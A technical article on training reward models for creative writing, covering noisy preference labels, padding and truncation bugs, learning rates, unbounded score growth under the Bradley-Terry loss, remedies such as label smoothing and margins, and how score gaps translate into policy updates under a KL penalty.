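Labeling mistakes do more damage on close pairs. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the models lost nearly all of the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Readers of fiction probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

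Published noise rates may include more than random label flips. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists 39% noise for HH-RLHF, the dataset Wu used, and 48% for SHP, which comes from Reddit. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, a model would learn almost nothing from 10,000 of its comparisons. But Pukdee and colleagues' model trained on that many and reached 78.4% on another dataset. The 48% must therefore include something else, perhaps systematic differences in what people prefer.

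A developer who knows the flip rate ε can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, but the algebra is the same here:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as recorded − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, whereas *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content. Neither method suits differences in taste, because if 40% of readers prefer the other story, their labels are not mistakes.

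The way to test for flipped labels is to have new readers label the same pairs without seeing the old labels. Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and then, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. Annotators asked to check their own recorded answers would probably miss most errors too.

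### Pairs that are too close

When two stories are about equally good, p is close to 0.5 and the label is close to random, even if everyone reads carefully. The students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* could not call a tie, so a reader who saw no difference still had to choose. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), three annotators compared 20 pairs of story continuations by two untrained variants of the same model, and their agreement was only fair.

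If annotators recorded their confidence, the test is to calculate accuracy at each confidence level. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, did this for a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, using a confidence scale from 1 to 9. Accuracy was 79.5% at 1 and 76.5% at 9, but only 58.9% at 4 and 58.1% at 6. The paper treats 1 as very low confidence and describes the high accuracy there as odd. More likely, 1 meant certainty that one summary was better and 9 meant certainty that the other was, which would also explain why the results include no 5. If so, the model did well on clear pairs but little better than chance on close ones.

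Low accuracy can also result from a model that is too small. In the same study, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on one batch of labels, which is about chance, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 65.3% on the same batch. A larger model is therefore worth trying before changing the pairs. If the pairs are the problem, the developer can compare stories that differ more in quality, but pairing every strong story with a very weak one causes the connectivity problem that Pukdee and colleagues describe.

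### Chosen and rejected swapped

If the code swaps chosen and rejected in every pair, the loss falls normally, but the model learns to prefer what readers disliked. Accuracy on held-out pairs also looks good, because the same code swapped them. The loss stays near 0.693 only when the code swaps about half the pairs, for example because it ignores a column that records which story appeared on the left, or merges two datasets with opposite conventions.

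Ties can cause a milder form of the problem. An example in Hugging Face's documentation converts chatbot votes into pairs. The code labels answer A as chosen if A won and B as chosen otherwise, which works because an earlier line removes ties. Without that line, every tie would become a win for B, and if the display order was random, these labels would be random too.

Bad data can go unnoticed for a long time. In UltraFeedback, some poor answers were rated 10 out of 10 and so became chosen texts. Argilla, a data-labelling company, found the error by sorting the answers by rating and reading the top ones, whose written critiques were highly negative. According to Wu, the corrected ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Reading 50 pairs exactly as the model receives them takes an hour or so and would catch most faults of this kind. Another quick test is to score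 a few good stories against copies with their sentences in random order. A trained model that prefers the scrambled copies has probably learned from reversed labels.

### The score comes from the wrong token

Texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. The score should come from the last real token. Hugging Face's documentation for the language model *CTRL* describes the usual rule. If the configuration defines a padding token, the classifier finds the last non-padding token in each row. If not, it takes the last position in the row, and when padding is added on the right, that position is padding for most texts.

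Padding on the left causes a different error. Lambert's example code counts the real tokens and reads the score at that position, which is correct only if the padding comes after the text. Suppose a row has 1,000 positions and a 600-token story fills the last 600. The code reads position 600, which holds the story's 200th token. If the story has only 400 tokens, the code reads position 400, which holds padding, and the hidden state there contains nothing about the story. If the code reads padding for both stories in a pair, they get nearly the same score, and the loss is 0.693 whatever the labels are.

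Hugging Face's Transformers library has had this fault too. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) corrected it across the library, but BioGPT kept the old rule until 2026. *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* (Ting Sun, 2026) replaced that rule, and Sun notes that the old code returned wrong scores and a wrong loss without any error message.

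Reading the score even one token too early can change it. *The N+ Implementation Details* reports a reward model's output at successive tokens of one summary. The output was 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token, which marks where the text stops, 0.24 at the question mark before it and −1.83 at the word before that. Training has adjusted only the score at the end-of-sequence token. The paper recommends a separate padding token, but TRL uses the end-of-sequence token for padding if the developer hasn't set one. The software may then treat the real end of a text as padding and read the token before it.

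You can test for these faults by scoring one story alone and then in a batch with a much longer one. The two scores should be almost identical. In the same paper, moving the padding from right to left changed a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average score by only about 0.0005.

### Long stories lose their endings

By default, TRL drops a pair if either text, together with its prompt, is longer than 1,024 tokens. LitBench accepts stories of up to 2,048 tokens, so this limit would discard some of its pairs. In WritingPreferenceBench, half of the chosen English texts have more than 962 words, which is usually well over 1,024 tokens, so the limit would probably discard more than half of the English pairs. The remaining pairs would over-represent short pieces.

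Other software cuts long texts instead of dropping them. *reducing memory*, a TRL documentation page about trainers that truncate, warns that a low limit removes important tokens from the end. In fiction, those tokens can be the reason the story was preferred. Without its last line, the LitBench story about the singer and the shampoo is just an account of a concert. The model would also have to score a text that stops mid-sentence.

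A developer can detect both problems by counting the pairs before and after preprocessing, and by decoding the last 50 tokens of some processed stories into text. If accuracy is near 50% only for pairs that exceeded the length limit, truncation is the likely cause.

### Learning rate and score layer

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, so the scores barely change if it is too low. If it is too high, early updates can damage the pretrained network so badly that it produces similar hidden states for every text, and the loss settles back near 0.693.

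Published learning rates range from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴. Ouyang and colleagues used 9 × 10⁻⁶ for their 6-billion-parameter model and found that changes of up to 50% made little difference. *The N+ Implementation Details* used 3 × 10⁻⁶, and Wu used 1 × 10⁻⁵ for his larger model. TRL's current default is 1 × 10⁻⁴, and an older version of Hugging Face's page gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A developer who trains all the weights of a large model with the current default uses a rate 10 to 30 times those in the three studies. Small adjustments are unlikely to fix a stuck run, so it makes more sense to try rates about a factor of three apart, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, for a few hundred steps each.

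Higher learning rates suit adapters, which are small sets of weights that developers add to a network and train while its original weights stay fixed. Hugging Face suggests a rate of about 10⁻³. It also highly recommends listing the new score layer among the modules to train and save, because the layer may otherwise keep its random starting values.

Low numerical precision can have the same effect as a low learning rate. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so an update of 0.00001 leaves it unchanged. TRL loads weights in 32-bit precision by default, but the developer can override this.

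The score layer's starting values also matter. *The N+ Implementation Details* draws them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of values in the hidden state. If d is 4,096, this is about 0.016. The paper notes that Stiennon and colleagues' article omits the square root by mistake, although their code includes it. Without it, the weights in this example would start 64 times smaller. The gradient reaches the rest of the network through these weights, so it would also be 64 times smaller at first. Weights that start too large produce random score gaps in the tens and a very high loss.

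The loss before the first update can reveal the second fault. That loss should be close to 0.693, or about 0.81 if the random score gaps have a standard deviation of 1. A starting loss of 20 means that the layer is badly scaled. A layer that starts too small gives almost exactly 0.693, which looks normal, so the developer has to check its weights directly.

### When two texts have similar hidden states

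Even with correct code and labels, some pairs teach the model very little. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, analysed how much each pair changes the weights. For the score layer, the size of the gradient is exactly

(1 − σ(Δ)) × ‖h_c − h_r‖

The first factor is the gradient weight, and the second is the distance between the two texts' hidden states. If the network responds smoothly to small changes, the gradient for the rest of the network can't exceed a fixed multiple of the product of these two factors.

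Suppose the model misranks two pairs equally badly, but the hidden states are 20 units apart in the first pair and 2 in the second. The second pair's gradient on the score layer is a tenth as large. One step of plain gradient descent on that layer, from its own gradient, corrects the second pair's score gap by only a hundredth as much, because the correction is proportional to the square of the distance.

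Xie and colleagues checked the analysis on RewardBench. Among pairs with nearly the same score gap, gradients grew with distance. Pairs in the reasoning category had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Many of these pairs are a working program and a broken one that differ by a character or two.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

running average of the distances / this pair's distance

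If the average is 10, a pair 2 units apart gets a weight of 5, and a pair 20 units apart gets 0.5. The running average matters because distances drift during training. Without it, average accuracy in one setting fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of the standard loss. Xie and colleagues trained two base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, and NormBT improved the average in all four cases:

| Base model and training data | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
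|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

They repeated the comparison with five random seeds and half the Unified-Feedback data. The average rose by 1.5 points, almost entirely because reasoning, the category with the closest pairs, rose by 5.2. The other three categories changed by about half a point or less. When they used the reward models to pick the best of up to 402 answers, a larger reward model also gave higher scores to the answers picked using NormBT.

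Two competent stories for one prompt might be a similar case. They share a premise, often characters and a setting, and a style if the same policy wrote both. A reader may prefer one for a single good final line. The network was originally trained to predict the next word, and that prediction is much the same after two finished stories, so the hidden states of their last tokens may be close. But differences in plot, names and voice may instead put those states far apart for reasons unrelated to quality. Xie and colleagues did not test creative writing, so a developer would have to measure the distances.

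NormBT might also do harm here, because it gives more weight to pairs of similar stories, and in fiction those pairs probably have the least reliable labels. The researchers trained on curated data without equally rated pairs, and they mention that noisy or near-duplicate pairs may need extra handling. NormBT also wouldn't help much if all the pairs were equally close, because each distance would be near the average and every weight near 1. It corrects an imbalance between close and distant pairs, so it is worth trying when accuracy is low mainly on close pairs that readers agree about.

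### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first, and each one narrows down what the later ones have to explain.

1. Train on 100 pairs, many times over. A large network can memorise this many even if the labels are random, so the loss should approach zero. If it stays near 0.693, the likely causes are the learning rate, the score layer, the token that supplies the score, or nearly identical hidden states. If it falls, the model can learn, but the labels may still be wrong and the endings missing.

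2. Shuffle the labels as a control. Swap chosen and rejected in a random half of the training pairs, train with the same settings, and compare the two models on held-out pairs with their real labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports average accuracy on RewardBench of 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% with half of them random and 53.2% with all of them random. On a second benchmark, fully random labels gave 45.2%. The control is therefore a better baseline than 50%. With 1,000 held-out pairs, a lead of 5 points over it is unlikely to be luck.

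3. Plot the score gap for every held-out pair. A narrow spike at zero means that the model barely distinguishes the texts. A wide, symmetrical spread around zero means that it does distinguish them, but by something unrelated to the labels, or that it has memorised its training pairs. In Wu's experiment, the gaps leaned clearly to the positive side with clean labels and moved towards zero as he swapped more of them. Two separate humps, one on each side of zero, suggest that part of the data has reversed labels. A developer who merged several datasets should plot each one separately.

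4. Relabel a sample. Have two new readers judge 200 pairs without seeing the old labels, and count how often they agree with each other and with the old labels. If the old labels came from single readers of the same kind, the two rates should be similar. If the readers agree with each other much more than with the old labels, something went wrong in collecting or processing the data, and agreement with the old labels well below 50% points to a swap. With 200 pairs the margin of error is about 7 points, which is enough to find a swap but gives only a rough noise floor.

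5. Compare the held-out loss with the noise floor. If two readers agree on 60% of pairs, the floor is between 0.555 and 0.590. A loss of 0.60 is then close to the limit, and the developer would gain more from extra readers per pair or from stories that differ more in quality than from a better model. A loss of 0.68 leaves a good deal to learn, so more pairs or a larger base model may help.

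## When the scores grow without limit

Training can also fail when the loss falls towards zero and the model ranks every training pair correctly. The scores keep moving apart for as long as training continues, because a wider gap always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss on a correctly ranked pair. Something else has to stop the growth, such as a contradictory label, an added penalty or the end of training.

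### Why there may be no best fit

Comparisons are separable if some set of scores ranks every pair the way the readers did. Doubling those scores doubles every gap and lowers every pair's loss. Doubling them again lowers the loss further, so no finite set of scores minimizes it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) describes the same problem in logistic regression, where the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow towards infinity.

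Data that contain contradictions may still have no finite best fit. In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition for one to exist in the classical model, which has one score per item. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Suppose stories A and B have each beaten the other once, and so have C and D, but A and B won every comparison with C and D. No ranking fits all these results, yet raising the scores of A and B together always lowers the loss. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* restates the condition as a diagram with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A finite best fit exists only if you can follow arrows from every item to every other.

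*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the scores stay finite only if the comparisons link all the items and the wins run in both directions. Developers can't check the second condition until they have the results. When it fails, some fitted probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, according to Butler and Whelan in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

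Repeated comparisons make failure unlikely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives an upper limit on its probability:

n(n − 1) × (κ / (1 + κ))^L

Here n is the number of items, κ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, and L is the smallest number of times judges compared any pair. For three stories whose strengths differ by at most a factor of 3, 20 comparisons of each pair lower the limit on the probability to 1.9%. With one comparison per pair, the formula gives 4.5, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

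### A story that wins every comparison

Suppose one story beats another every time, and each training step adds the gradient weight, 1 − σ(Δ), to the gap Δ between their scores. The weight is 0.5 when the gap is zero and shrinks as the gap grows. For large gaps it is close to e^(−Δ), so the gap grows roughly as the natural logarithm of the number of steps. If the story wins only 90% of the time, each step adds 0.9 − σ(Δ) instead, and the gap stops growing at ln 9, or about 2.2, where the predicted preference is 90%.

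| Training steps | Gap if the story always wins | Loss | Gap if it wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.099 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 2.2 |

The loss is a poor guide to the size of the scores here, because it falls by only about 0.01 between steps 100 and 10,000 while the gap doubles. The gap grows logarithmically only under plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the gap can grow faster.

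*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows how a small difference between probabilities near certainty can greatly change a model's other predictions. In its example, readers prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. Two models learn the 2% correctly, but for A over C one learns 99.99% and the other 98.01%. The Bradley-Terry formula then determines their predictions for A against B, a pair nobody has compared. The first model predicts that 99.5% of readers will prefer A (the paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%), and the second predicts 50%. The gap between the scores for A and C is 9.2 points in the first model and 3.9 in the second, and a difference in training length alone could produce this.

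### One label per pair

Preference data for language models are nearly always separable. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset compares each text only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N texts. Estimating a separate score for each text would take on the order of N log N comparisons. Public chatbot rankings easily meet that requirement, and one has 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.

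If each text appears in only one pair, no label can contradict another. A pair on which readers would split 60–40 gets a single label, which the loss treats as a 100% preference. The gap between the two scores should be 0.41, but training pushes it towards infinity, and four times in ten it favours the text that fewer readers would prefer. LitBench's labels cannot contradict one another even when a story appears in several pairs, because vote counts rank all the stories for a prompt in a single order.

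The network must also be flexible enough to fit the labels, and large networks are. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 values, and the hidden-state differences for 4,096 pairs are linearly independent. Then some setting of the final layer alone scores every chosen text exactly one point above the rejected one, even if the labels are random. Training usually changes the rest of the network too, so the model can fit far more than 4,096 pairs.

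Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that a single label can put the wrong option at the top of a ranking. In their example, the first of three options has a true score of 1 and the others have 0. Judges compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, the best fit places it infinitely far above the first. A policy trained to maximise these scores would then always choose the third option.

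### Why developers often stop after one epoch

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that their reward model's loss on new comparisons could rise after the first epoch, and many developers have since trained theirs for only one. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a commercial language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch.

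The loss on held-out pairs can rise while accuracy stays the same, because a wrongly ranked pair adds more loss as its score gap widens. If a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and gives every pair the same gap, widening that gap from 0.85 to 5 raises the held-out loss from 0.61 to 1.51.

Zhu and colleagues also explain why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset makes each item's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. An item with one lucky win therefore moves only slightly, far less than an item with hundreds of wins, and it gains a huge lead only if training continues.

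In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova studied in detail what happens in later epochs. They used two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). On each dataset they trained 25 models with 1 billion parameters on different subsets, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and new to the other five. The difference between the two groups' predictions for a pair measures how much the models memorised it.

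Accuracy on new pairs was highest after one epoch, at 65% and 72%, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the same pairs came up again. The trained adapters had only about 2% as many weights as the full network, but this was enough to memorise the data.

Much of the memorisation was of easy pairs. When people strongly preferred one answer, models that had trained on the pair predicted that preference much more confidently, while models that hadn't did little better than on other pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that widening the score gaps on such pairs is a safe way to reduce the loss. On PRISM, the training loss required wider gaps where people's ratings were further apart, which must explain part of the effect. But the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

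The models also learned to score longer, more complex answers higher, then memorised the exceptions in which a short answer had won. They still applied the general rule to new pairs. If the same happens with fiction, a model could rank every brilliant short piece in its training data correctly and still score the longer of two new stories higher.

Developers can save the model at several points, including during the first epoch, and keep the version with the lowest held-out loss. But a slightly lower loss may not mean a better model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared several models with 44 million parameters whose validation losses differed only slightly. When the researchers picked answers by score, selecting more strongly eventually lowered the answers' actual quality with some models, but not with the one with the highest loss.

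### Where the growth happens

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth in scores to the hidden states. Apart from a constant, a score is the length (norm) of the final layer's weight vector times the length of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between them. After training, the weight vector's length was still close to its starting value of 1, so the wider gaps between scores had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the chosen and rejected texts' hidden states grew throughout training, and so did the spread of that distance across pairs. The researchers argue that the growing spread in the length of the hidden states is the main reason reward models generalise poorly.

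Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss: the square of the average score in each batch, multiplied by a weight λ. The penalty is smallest when the batch's scores sum to zero. They trained models on 51,200 pairs of answers written by 17 language models, with labels from an existing reward model, and tested them on four kinds of new pairs:

- the same prompts, with new answers by the same 17 models
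- new prompts, with answers by the same models
- the same prompts, with answers by four other models
- new prompts, with answers by the four other models.

The penalty gave the best results in all four tests. Changing the writers hurt results more than changing the prompts, which matters because a policy in training is also a new writer to the reward model. For one model with the standard loss, agreement with the true ranking (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order) was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the writers were new as well.

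It is less clear why the penalty works. The penalty as printed does not limit the gaps between scores, because 50 and −50 sum to zero just as 0.5 and −0.5 do. However, the gradient that the paper derives from it is proportional to each text's own score. That gradient belongs to a different penalty, on the sum of the squared scores, which would limit the gaps. Readers cannot tell from the formulas which version produced the results.

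Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences. The model with the largest λ was more accurate than a model with the standard loss on the hard pairs (55.7% against 47.8%) but less accurate on the easy ones (81.9% against 88.4%). Overall accuracy was almost the same (70.0% against 70.1%). For fiction, the gain on hard pairs might outweigh the loss on easy ones, since a policy's stories for one prompt tend to be close in quality. However, the standard-loss model came from another team, so the penalty may not be the only difference between the two.

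The researchers then used a reward model with a smaller λ to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, reinforcement learning shortened the average answer by 40% (from 2,247 to 1,337), compared with only 3% when the standard reward model was used. The paper also reports a 7% relative gain in length-corrected win rate, from 8.41% to 9.02%. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The drop in length is much better established, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the policy would write better stories.

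### What each remedy does to the best gap

The remedies are easiest to compare by asking what gap they would produce if training ran forever on a pair whose labels all agree.

| Remedy | What it changes | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | infinite |
| Score centring | penalises the batch's average score | infinite |
| Penalty on squared scores, weight 0.01 | pulls every score towards zero | 3.9 |
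| Label smoothing, 10% | sets the target to 90% instead of 100% | 2.2 |
| Iterative data smoothing | moves each label towards the model's prediction | finite, depends on the settings |
| Hinge loss with margin m | stops the push once the gap reaches m | m or anything larger |
| Fixed or adaptive margin | subtracts a margin from the gap | infinite |
| Bayesian regularisation, weight 1 | pulls the prediction towards an even split | 0.7 |

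Score centring only fixes the zero point, which the standard loss leaves free. A penalty on squared scores, known as ridge or L2 regularisation, limits the gap between scores, and statisticians use it for this purpose. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses this penalty because its comparisons are so sparse that there is always a ranking that agrees with every one. A strong penalty made its results worse, while the weaker penalties tested all worked about equally well.

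With label smoothing, the developer replaces the target of 1 with 1 − ε, and the best gap becomes ln((1 − ε)/ε). *Command A* uses soft labels of this kind, with 0.999 for its most reliable pairs and 0.5 for ties, so the best gaps are 6.9 and 0. With the correction for randomly flipped labels described in the previous section, the loss on a pair that has only one label instead falls below zero and keeps falling as the gap widens, so a developer who uses this correction needs some other limit on the scores.

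Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction after each epoch. Scores change faster for items that appear in many comparisons, so the model learns the true preference for these items before the labels have moved much. For rare items, the labels soften first and the scores stay close together.

Zhu and colleagues state that the process has only one resting point, with a gap of zero and a label of 0.5. Their equations support this when readers disagree about a pair, which means that a developer must stop before the method erases what the model has learned. If all the labels agree, though, the same equations have many resting points. Starting from equal scores, the gap then settles where

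Δ = R × (1 − σ(Δ))

where R is how fast the scores change relative to the labels. The gap is 0.4 if R is 1, 1.6 if R is 10, and 3.4 if R is 100. In the researchers' tests on chatbot answers, the held-out loss kept falling with this method after the standard loss had begun to overfit. They also went back to the best saved version of the model at the end of each epoch, which probably helped.

Hinge loss is max(0, m − Δ), so a pair stops affecting the weights once its score gap Δ reaches m. In tests by Hong and colleagues, it sometimes beat the standard loss on answers by new writers. Focal loss, one of several alternatives tried in *Skywork-Reward* (2024), gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks well. This slows the growth of the scores but doesn't set a limit.

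Bayesian methods start from a belief about the preference, chosen before looking at any labels. One simple version adds invented results to the data. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) develops this approach. If each story in a pair gets one invented win, a single real win makes the count two to one, and the fitted preference for the winner is 2/3.

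Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, obtain the same number from a neural network. Their model takes some example preferences as input along with the texts, and outputs a distribution over the probability that readers prefer the chosen text. The loss includes a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a uniform distribution. They prove that each pair's loss then has exactly one minimum, at a finite gap. With λ = 1, the best prediction is 2/3, a gap of 0.7. With λ = 0.1, it is 11/12, a gap of 2.4. The penalty's weight falls as the number of examples grows, so the predictions can become more confident. The proof assumes each pair's outputs can take any value, but a real network shares its parameters among all pairs.

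### Ratings and comparisons on the same data

Training on ratings avoids the problem in another way. If the loss is the squared difference between the score and a rating from 0 to 4, it is lowest when the score equals the average rating, so training doesn't push the score past that average. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with Bradley-Terry training by collecting both kinds of judgment on the same pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators rated each answer, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

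The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter models on these data with three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss and tested them on RewardBench. The regular version ignores the strength of the preference, a number m from 1 to 3. The margin version subtracts m from the score gap. The scaled version multiplies the pair's loss by m, as if the pair appeared m times in the data.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard category |
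|---|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Ratings first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% | 85.7% |

The rating model and the scaled Bradley-Terry model were only 0.3 points apart, and Wang and colleagues conclude that using all the information in the data matters more than its format. The two formats also complement each other. In 45.5% of the pairs that annotators rated equally helpful, they still had a consistent preference for one answer. Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the best result in the table.

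The rating models' scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, while the researchers' final model, an extension of the last one in the table, gave RewardBench's answers scores from −33.5 to 2.65. Part of that range may come from an extra step that exaggerated the weight changes from Bradley-Terry training. Scores with such a wide range can still rank answers well, but they complicate policy training.

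These results apply to pairs that annotators agreed on. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers removed the 10% with the widest disagreement and another 22% whose average preference was close to zero. The same filter might remove most of the data for fiction.

### Margins and disputed pairs

Adding a margin changes which pairs affect training most, though the loss still keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. With a margin of 3, a pair with equal scores has a gradient weight of 0.95 instead of 0.5, and the gradient stays strong until the chosen text is several points ahead. This suits pairs with a known difference in quality, such as a finished story and a copy with its sentences shuffled. The reward model should score such texts far apart, and a stronger gradient is unlikely to teach it anything false.

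The margin exaggerates small majorities. Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B, and the developer applies the same margin to every label, whichever story won. Without a margin, the score gap that minimizes the loss is 0.41. It rises to 0.73 with a margin of 1 and to 2.32 with a margin of 3. In a model trained without a margin, a gap of 2.32 would mean that 91% of readers prefer A. Hinge loss has a similar flaw, because its best gap equals the margin whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

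The evidence on close pairs mostly supports the same conclusion. Verhoeven and colleagues quote Llama 2's developers, who found that a margin improved accuracy on clearly different answers and reduced it on similar ones. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the margin lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on Chat-Hard, which compares good answers with great ones. But when the models had first trained on ratings, the margin raised accuracy by 0.9 points.

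An adaptive margin is different for each pair. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, designed one for role-play, where a chatbot speaks as a fictional character and quality is largely subjective. Their Act-Adaptive Margin needs no extra labels, because the reward model keeps its word-predicting layer and computes the margin itself:

M = prediction loss on the rejected text − prediction loss on the chosen text

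If the model assigns the chosen reply a much higher probability than the rejected one, M is large and training pushes their scores far apart. If it assigns the chosen reply a lower probability, M is negative and the label has less influence. When the two scores are equal, the gradient weight is 0.88 if M is 2 and 0.12 if M is −2. A second loss term trains the model to keep predicting good role-play, so that its probabilities remain informative.

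Fang and colleagues report that their reward model ranked replies 13% better than a standard Bradley-Terry model. Their method also adds training pairs from a pool of 20,000 unlabelled examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the margin.

The margin could cause two problems with stories. The printed formula sums the loss over all the tokens in a text. If a model's loss is about 3 per token, a rejected story that is 50 tokens longer than the chosen one would add 150 to the margin, far more than any difference in quality would. Averaging over tokens would avoid this. The margin also uses probability as a measure of quality, so a story that readers chose for its unexpected ending or unusual prose could get a small or negative margin. The reward model would then learn less from it than from a conventional winner.

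For disputed pairs, the most direct solution is to have several readers judge each pair and use their vote share as the target. If 18 of 30 readers choose A, the target is 60% and the best gap is 0.41, without a margin. Unanimous votes would still push the gap towards infinity, but adding one invented vote for each story prevents this. Three votes out of three then give a target of 80% and a gap of 1.4, while 30 out of 30 give 97% and a gap of 3.4.

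## From scores to policy updates

Once the reward model is trained, a developer can use it to train the policy to write stories that score well. The result depends on the gaps between the scores, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and how the training algorithm turns scores into updates.

### The objective and its exact solution

For each prompt, training usually tries to maximise

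average score of the policy's texts − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the initial policy. The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from it. You can estimate this term by sampling texts from the policy and averaging ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over them. The average is zero if the two models are identical. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing a single high-scoring answer every time.

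In symbols, the best policy for this objective, which Zhao derives, is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × e^(r/β) over all possible texts. To see why this policy is the best one, rewrite the objective as

β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes this kind of training as matching a target distribution. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for stories, because that would mean scoring every possible story, so training algorithms approach the target by sampling.

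For any two texts, Z(x) cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

### How small majorities grow

Under the Bradley-Terry model, e^(r(A) − r(B)) is the readers' odds of preferring A to B. Full training multiplies the policy's starting odds of producing A rather than B by the readers' odds raised to the power 1/β. A score gap of 0.3 means a 57–43 split among readers, or odds of 1.35. With β = 0.05, the policy's starting odds are multiplied by 1.35 to the 20th power, which is about 400.

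| β | Odds of the favoured text multiplied by | Its share, if both texts started out equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | about 10 trillion | almost 100% |

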